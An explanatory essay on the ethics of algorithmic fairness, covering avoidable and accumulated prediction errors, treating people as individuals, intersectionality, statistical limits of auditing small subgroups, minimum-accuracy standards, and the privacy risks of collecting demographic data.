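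Avoidability is central to the account of the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone. In his handout for their paper, *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar states that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a "disproportionate decline" in its performance for systematically advantaged ones. Lazar and Stone argue that researchers routinely treat advantaged people as the normal case, so products from sensors to medical research work better for those people, which helps keep other groups disadvantaged. Developers therefore have a reason to give disadvantaged groups priority.

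In the earlier 90/10 example, the slope is reversed in the minority. If the minority is a disadvantaged group and the records show who belongs to which group, separate slopes would remove all the errors, so the pooled model is unjust under the principle. If the records don't show this, the developer can protect the minority only by making less use of the feature. Ignoring it entirely reduces the error for each member of the minority by more than twice as much as it raises the error for each member of the majority, but the average error across both groups nearly triples. Whether this loss of accuracy is disproportionate depends on how much extra weight the minority deserves, which the principle doesn't specify.

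Lazar and Stone also treat predictive injustice as a matter of degree. It is less serious if the gap is merely a statistical artefact, as in the earlier hospital example, where every patient's score was correct but the model missed more cases in one group. It is more serious if the gap comes from past injustice, or if the organisation using the model is powerful. The errors on darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* look like a serious case, because better predictions were probably possible.

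The principle protects only systematically disadvantaged groups. If a network misreads some patients' X-rays because a technician took them from an unusual angle, those patients would have no claim under the principle, however large the gap in accuracy.

### Treating people as individuals

A person may object to being judged by a group pattern without knowing anything about error rates. *Differences that make a difference* describes an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. She might tell an employer who expects women to leave, "Don't judge me by my group!"

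It is hard to say what the employer has done wrong. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) discusses a Philadelphia lunch counter whose managers told staff in 1965 not to serve troublemakers. Staff turned away anyone who looked queer. Beeghly argues that these customers would have had a complaint even if young queer customers really were rowdier on average, because the staff did not judge them by their own behaviour. So judging someone by an accurate generalisation can still wrong them. But judging by group is sometimes harmless, as when a lost child in a shop assumes that a person in uniform works there. Beeghly concludes that the failure to treat people as individuals can explain only part of what is wrong with stereotyping.

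Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), distinguishes two meanings of the demand. In the thin sense, treating people as individuals means using narrower categories and more information, as a football manager does who plans training for each player. This is worth doing when better decisions justify the effort. In the thick sense, it is a form of respect, and the argument for it runs as follows:

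1. People are individuals in a morally important sense because they shape their own lives through their choices.
2. Respecting this requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of a person's choices, if it is relevant and reasonably available.
3. A decision-maker who relies on a group pattern and disregards such evidence does not show this respect.
4. The decision-maker therefore wrongs the person.

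Under this argument, decision-makers may still use statistics about groups. According to Eidelson, respect for individuality can require a decision-maker to consider more facts, but never to leave out true and relevant ones. Sometimes a decision-maker needs to know people's group to understand their choices. In Dwork and colleagues' example of engineering and finance students, an employer who ignores group membership will misread a talented minority student's choice of engineering as a sign of weakness.

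The argument is weaker in medicine. A risk score based on age and blood pressure may fit Brazilian patients badly, but using it doesn't disregard their choices. Any complaint those patients have must be about harm or unequal accuracy.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that statistical discrimination is wrong in itself. *We Are All Different* (2011) argues that a decision-maker treats someone as an individual by using all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics about groups. By this account, a bank with only a broad pattern to go on could misjudge many applicants and still treat each as an individual. Beeghly argues that neither this account nor Eidelson's explains in general when stereotyping is wrong.

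### Members whom a uniform picture leaves out

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). One of its main examples is a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off recent recruits during a recession. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired White women before 1964, and it treated race as a separate matter. It refused to let the plaintiffs sue as Black women. This reasoning resembles an audit that checks race and gender separately and so overlooks a lender who rejects every Black woman.

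The philosopher Elizabeth Spelman criticised feminist theory on similar grounds in *Inessential Woman* (1988). She argued that writers who described the condition of women in general had often described that of White middle-class women. In her view, gender and race are not separable, so other women's condition cannot be described by adding racism to that account.

Together, these works support a third argument:

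1. A description of a group as uniform usually fits its largest or most influential members best.
2. Other members may face harms of a different kind, rather than more or less of the same harm.
3. Laws, tests and models based on the description will miss those harms.
4. People who rely on the description therefore deny those members recognition, and sometimes a legal remedy.

This argument applies even when nobody makes a wrong prediction about a particular person. A company that asks a language model what Black women think and gets a hundred nearly identical answers will overlook the real Black women who disagree.

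The US Supreme Court raised a related objection in *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), a case about electoral districts, when it called it demeaning to assume that voters of one race "think alike". Eidelson replies that a reasonable prediction that Black voters in a state will tend to vote together need not disrespect anyone. An official can expect most members of a group to vote one way while recognising that many will not. By this reasoning, a forecast that shows the spread of opinion within a group is less open to the objection than one that gives only the most common view.

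### The case for tolerating ill-fitting patterns

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgement relies on generalisation. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. Any prediction about a person draws on what happened in other cases that seem similar.
2. A finer category, or even an individual test, therefore replaces one generalisation with another.
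3. So a decision-maker does not wrong people merely by applying a generalisation that fails to fit them.

Suppose a town bans a breed of dog that often bites. The ban is unfair to gentle dogs of that breed, so the town decides to test each dog instead. But the test relies on another generalisation, that dogs which growl at a tester are more likely to bite, so the town will misjudge a gentle dog that growls at testers. Similarly, a developer who replaces the category "Asian" with finer categories such as "Burmese" and "Korean" will still misjudge Burmese Americans who don't fit the Burmese pattern. Whether to use finer categories therefore depends on whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

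A second objection is that unequal accuracy can be unfortunate without being unjust. The philosopher Brian Hedden makes this point with coin tosses. In a simplified version, everyone in two rooms holds a coin, and a predictor is given the exact chance that each coin will land heads. In the first room, each chance is either 90% or 10%. In the second, each is either 60% or 40%. The best possible predictor always picks the more likely side. It is wrong 10% of the time in the first room and 40% of the time in the second, even though nobody has been careless or prejudiced.

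Equal accuracy can also be a poor goal. Suppose a model misreads 5% of scans from 900 majority patients and 15% of scans from 100 minority patients. A hospital could equalise the error rates by deliberately corrupting some of the majority's results, but this would add about 90 mistakes and help nobody. If unequal accuracy were unjust in itself, this would remove an injustice, which seems absurd.

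### Avoidable and accumulated errors

Schauer answers the complaint that generalising is wrong in itself, but people can also object that a generalisation is needlessly coarse. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of Barocas and colleagues' textbook, defends this objection while accepting that fully individual assessment is impossible. For example, a fire service that rejects all women because fewer women meet its strength requirements could instead give every applicant a fitness test. The test also generalises, but it makes fewer mistakes at a modest cost. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach similarly argue that, in societies with structural injustice, algorithms used on their own are procedurally unjust because they are too crude in deciding which cases are relevantly similar.

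Errors also matter more when they fall on the same people repeatedly. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of an employer who rejects left-handed applicants. This is arbitrary but does limited harm if only one employer does it, but if employers, lenders and schools all reject left-handed people, handedness starts to determine a person's place in society. An ill-fitting credit score could have a similar effect if most lenders use it, since the people it scores inaccurately would have few other places to borrow.

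Lazar and Stone agree that Hedden's idealised case involves no injustice, because the difference in accuracy has an innocent explanation and nothing depends on the predictions. They argue that the difference begins to seem unfair once the predictions bring repeated benefits and burdens, and more so in a society that already disadvantages one group. Thin credit files differ from the coins in Hedden's case because lenders who refuse people credit may have helped to create the poor records that later lenders use.

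*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test for such cases, based on whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. It concludes that a predictive policing algorithm fails this test, that a camera-based system passes it, and that punishing people based on evidence that fails it is morally problematic. A thin credit file might pass if people with short records would default more often even in a society with equal access to credit. However, refusing a loan is not a punishment, so a lender could argue that the test does not apply.

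In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) argues that even accurate decisions can be objectionable. When a society's inequalities follow race or gender, employers start to treat these traits as signs of skill. People who expect rejection then have less reason to train, which confirms the employers' belief. Eidelson argues that selection by merit can worsen this pattern even if an all-knowing employer always picks the best candidates. A model that fitted every subgroup perfectly would therefore still be open to this objection. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman instead locates the wrong in how a decision-maker treats the individual, making someone who has already suffered an injustice worse off by counting its effects against them.

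The corrupted scans example is a strong objection to a rule that requires equal accuracy and nothing else. It does not apply to a rule that requires adequate accuracy for everyone, or to Lazar and Stone's principle, which never requires a developer to make predictions worse unless someone disadvantaged benefits.

### How finely to divide people

If avoidable errors can wrong people, developers have a reason to look for them in small subgroups. But small subgroups provide little evidence. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so 10,000 records leave about ten people per cell. If a model misjudges two of the ten, the observed error rate is 20%, with a margin of

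1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10) ≈ 0.25

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 25 percentage points above the measured rate. This formula is unreliable for such a small sample, and an exact calculation gives a range of about 3% to 56%. To reduce the margin to 5 points, a developer would need about 246 people per cell, or roughly 250,000 records in total. Even that total assumes cells of equal size, and real cells are often very unequal.

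*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example in which three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 subgroups, even without age. Developers who use broad groups may miss the people a model serves worst, but if they use every combination, they may be unable to tell real failures from chance. Partial pooling can make the estimates more stable, but it has to assume that small groups are somewhat alike.

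Some rules deal with the problem by letting auditors ignore small groups. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools but allows auditors to exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Each of the 1,024 cells would contain about 0.1% of the data, which is below that threshold.

### A minimum standard for every subgroup

Himmelreich and colleagues propose that a fairness measure should meet three requirements:

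- **Minimal justice:** the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others, especially groups that already face injustice.
- **Consistent conceptualisation:** the measure must apply one idea of fairness throughout. A measure of equality should not make an exception that lets a few people face severe discrimination.
- **Incentive compatibility:** developers must not be able to improve their result by collecting less data or by knowingly making wrong predictions.

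They argue that Kearns and colleagues' rule, which multiplies each subgroup's gap by its size, violates the first requirement because it tolerates larger gaps in smaller groups. It may also violate the third. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data. The subgroup's score is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. If the developer collects more records from the subgroup until it makes up 20% of the data, the score rises to 0.14 unless the model improves. With a limit of 0.05, the model would pass before the extra data and fail afterwards. An auditor could reduce the incentive not to collect more data by using the subgroup's known share of the population instead of its share of the records, but the rule would still tolerate larger gaps in smaller groups.

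Himmelreich and colleagues suggest replacing equality with sufficiency, which means that the model must perform well enough for everyone. They describe two tests. The optimist assumes that the model meets the minimum for every subgroup until the data show otherwise. The pessimist assumes that it fails for some subgroup until the data show that it doesn't. For a subgroup of n people with an observed accuracy of m, they calculate

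m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

The optimist uses the upper figure and the pessimist uses the lower one. A model's overall score is its lowest figure for any subgroup, so weak evidence or poor performance for one subgroup limits the whole score. The table applies the formula to invented results.

| Observed accuracy | People tested | Pessimist's figure | Optimist's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 59% | 100% |
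| 80% | 1,000 | 78% | 82% |
| 60% | 10 | 35% | 85% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 57% | 63% |

If the minimum is 70%, the optimist objects only to the last result and the pessimist accepts only the second. The choice between the tests is mainly about who should bear the uncertainty. Under the optimist's test, a small subgroup may suffer from a bad model that nobody can prove is bad, while under the pessimist's, everyone may go without a good model because a few subgroups are too small to test. The pessimist's test seems better suited to decisions where mistakes do serious harm.

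The optimist's test could also discourage developers from collecting data, since more data might reveal a failure. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on increasingly large samples of standard fairness datasets. Both scores generally rose with the amount of data, but accuracy tended to rise too. The experiment therefore does not rule out the problem for a developer who would collect more data only to test an existing model.

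The simple formula fails in the smallest subgroups. If a model is right about all ten people in a subgroup, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% with a margin of error of zero, while an exact calculation supports only an accuracy of about 74% or more. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that their method also needs a correction for false alarms from testing many subgroups, and they offer the two measures as illustrations rather than finished tools.

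One moral objection to sufficiency is that it allows large inequalities above the minimum. Microsoft's 2017 product classified about 79% of darker-skinned women and all lighter-skinned men correctly, so it would pass either test if the minimum were 70%. A company that sets its own minimum could also choose one that its model already meets.

### Choosing groups by context

Developers may not need to test every combination of identities. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that the number of groups becomes unmanageable only in the abstract, because the law, history and purpose of a system usually show which groups matter. Crenshaw made the case for intersectionality by considering only Black and White men and women. In Wang's example, the developers of a chatbot that teaches algebra might examine gender, race, age and learning ability, add combinations where they have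 a specific reason to expect a problem, and leave out marital status.

Context also affects where to draw the lines between groups. One test of language models grouped people by age, from 20 to 100, and looked for discrimination against those over 60. Wang points out that the main American law against age discrimination in employment protects people from about age 40, a cutoff that would have given the test a better basis.

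However, this approach mainly finds problems that people already expect. It would probably have missed the chest X-ray groups that Bissoto and colleagues discovered, most of which did not correspond to race or sex. A broad automated search, such as the one used in multicalibration, can complement expert knowledge, as long as someone checks the results on new data.

Wang's main argument is that researchers need a reason to apply methods or findings from one form of oppression to another. One benchmark took stereotypes about particular groups and applied each to every group. It turned the claim that women should not work in science into the claim that Asians should not, although the common stereotype about Asians is nearly the reverse. Research has found that hate speech detectors designed for a particular group work better than general ones. A comparison of 19 methods for coping with changes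 in data gave inconsistent results across attributes, so a method that works for race may not work for gender.

The groups that standard categories leave out also differ from one another. A multiracial person may reasonably be counted in two racial groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. People with disabilities may have little in common beyond how others treat them, so a single error rate for the whole category may describe few of them.

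Wang accepts that some methods work for more than one form of discrimination. Measures of the pay gap between men and women, for example, can also reveal a gap for people with disabilities, whom researchers often overlook. But Wang's argument limits how far the lending studies generalise. Their evidence that features relate to default in much the same way for minority and other borrowers does not show that the same is true for people with and without disabilities, or for ethnic groups in another country.

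### The risks of recording more about people

Testing finer subgroups requires recording more about each person, which can itself cause harm. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), warn that categories can become rigid once institutions rely on them. Analysts may assume a difference between racial groups is natural when it comes from how others treat those groups. People may also change their behaviour to fit a category, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the "looping effect". Fixed labels fit particularly poorly when identities change, as some people's gender does.

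Broad labels can also hide disadvantaged subgroups. Andrus and Villeneuve note that a common method of guessing race from surname and address can assign people only to six broad census categories, so it cannot reveal differences among Asian Americans. Asking people directly is usually more accurate, but many will not answer. Letting people choose and update their own labels reduces the risk of misclassification but does not remove it.

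Privacy becomes harder to protect as categories become finer. If ten yes-or-no attributes divide 10,000 records into 1,024 cells, anyone who knows all ten facts about a person can narrow the search to about ten records. One safeguard, k-anonymity, merges categories until every combination covers at least k people. With k set at 20, a developer would have to merge most of the cells and lose much of the detail needed for the audit. Another safeguard, differential privacy, typically adds random noise to the results. An error of five people hardly matters in a group of 10,000 but makes a count of ten almost useless.

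Organisations may also use the data for new purposes. The US government developed a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and recommend programmes for them. In March 2020, officials directed the Bureau of Prisons to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Many users of the dating app Grindr stopped sharing their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. Such uses are more dangerous for people whom a government might detain or deport because of what the records reveal.

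Refusing to collect data can also cause harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most local and state records in the United States often omitted race, which obscured the virus's effect on Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. A company that records nothing about its users' identities may discriminate without anyone being able to prove it.

Andrus and Villeneuve therefore look for ways to control the data rather than ban its collection. A trusted third party can hold people's demographic details and use encrypted calculations to report only overall results. In a data trust or cooperative, members pool their information voluntarily and help decide how others may use it. Such bodies could also give a group some say in how it is defined and what counts as fair treatment. But data from volunteers can still reveal patterns that expose people who never agreed to take part.

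For many audits, a small sample of well-informed volunteers may be safer than adding sensitive details to every customer's file. Where a subgroup is too small for useful statistics, interviews can reveal failures that an error rate would miss. Interviewees can also question whether an organisation should use the system at all, which an audit of error rates may neglect. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that when the system itself does the greater harm, collecting demographic data to make it fairer may draw attention away from the decision to deploy it.
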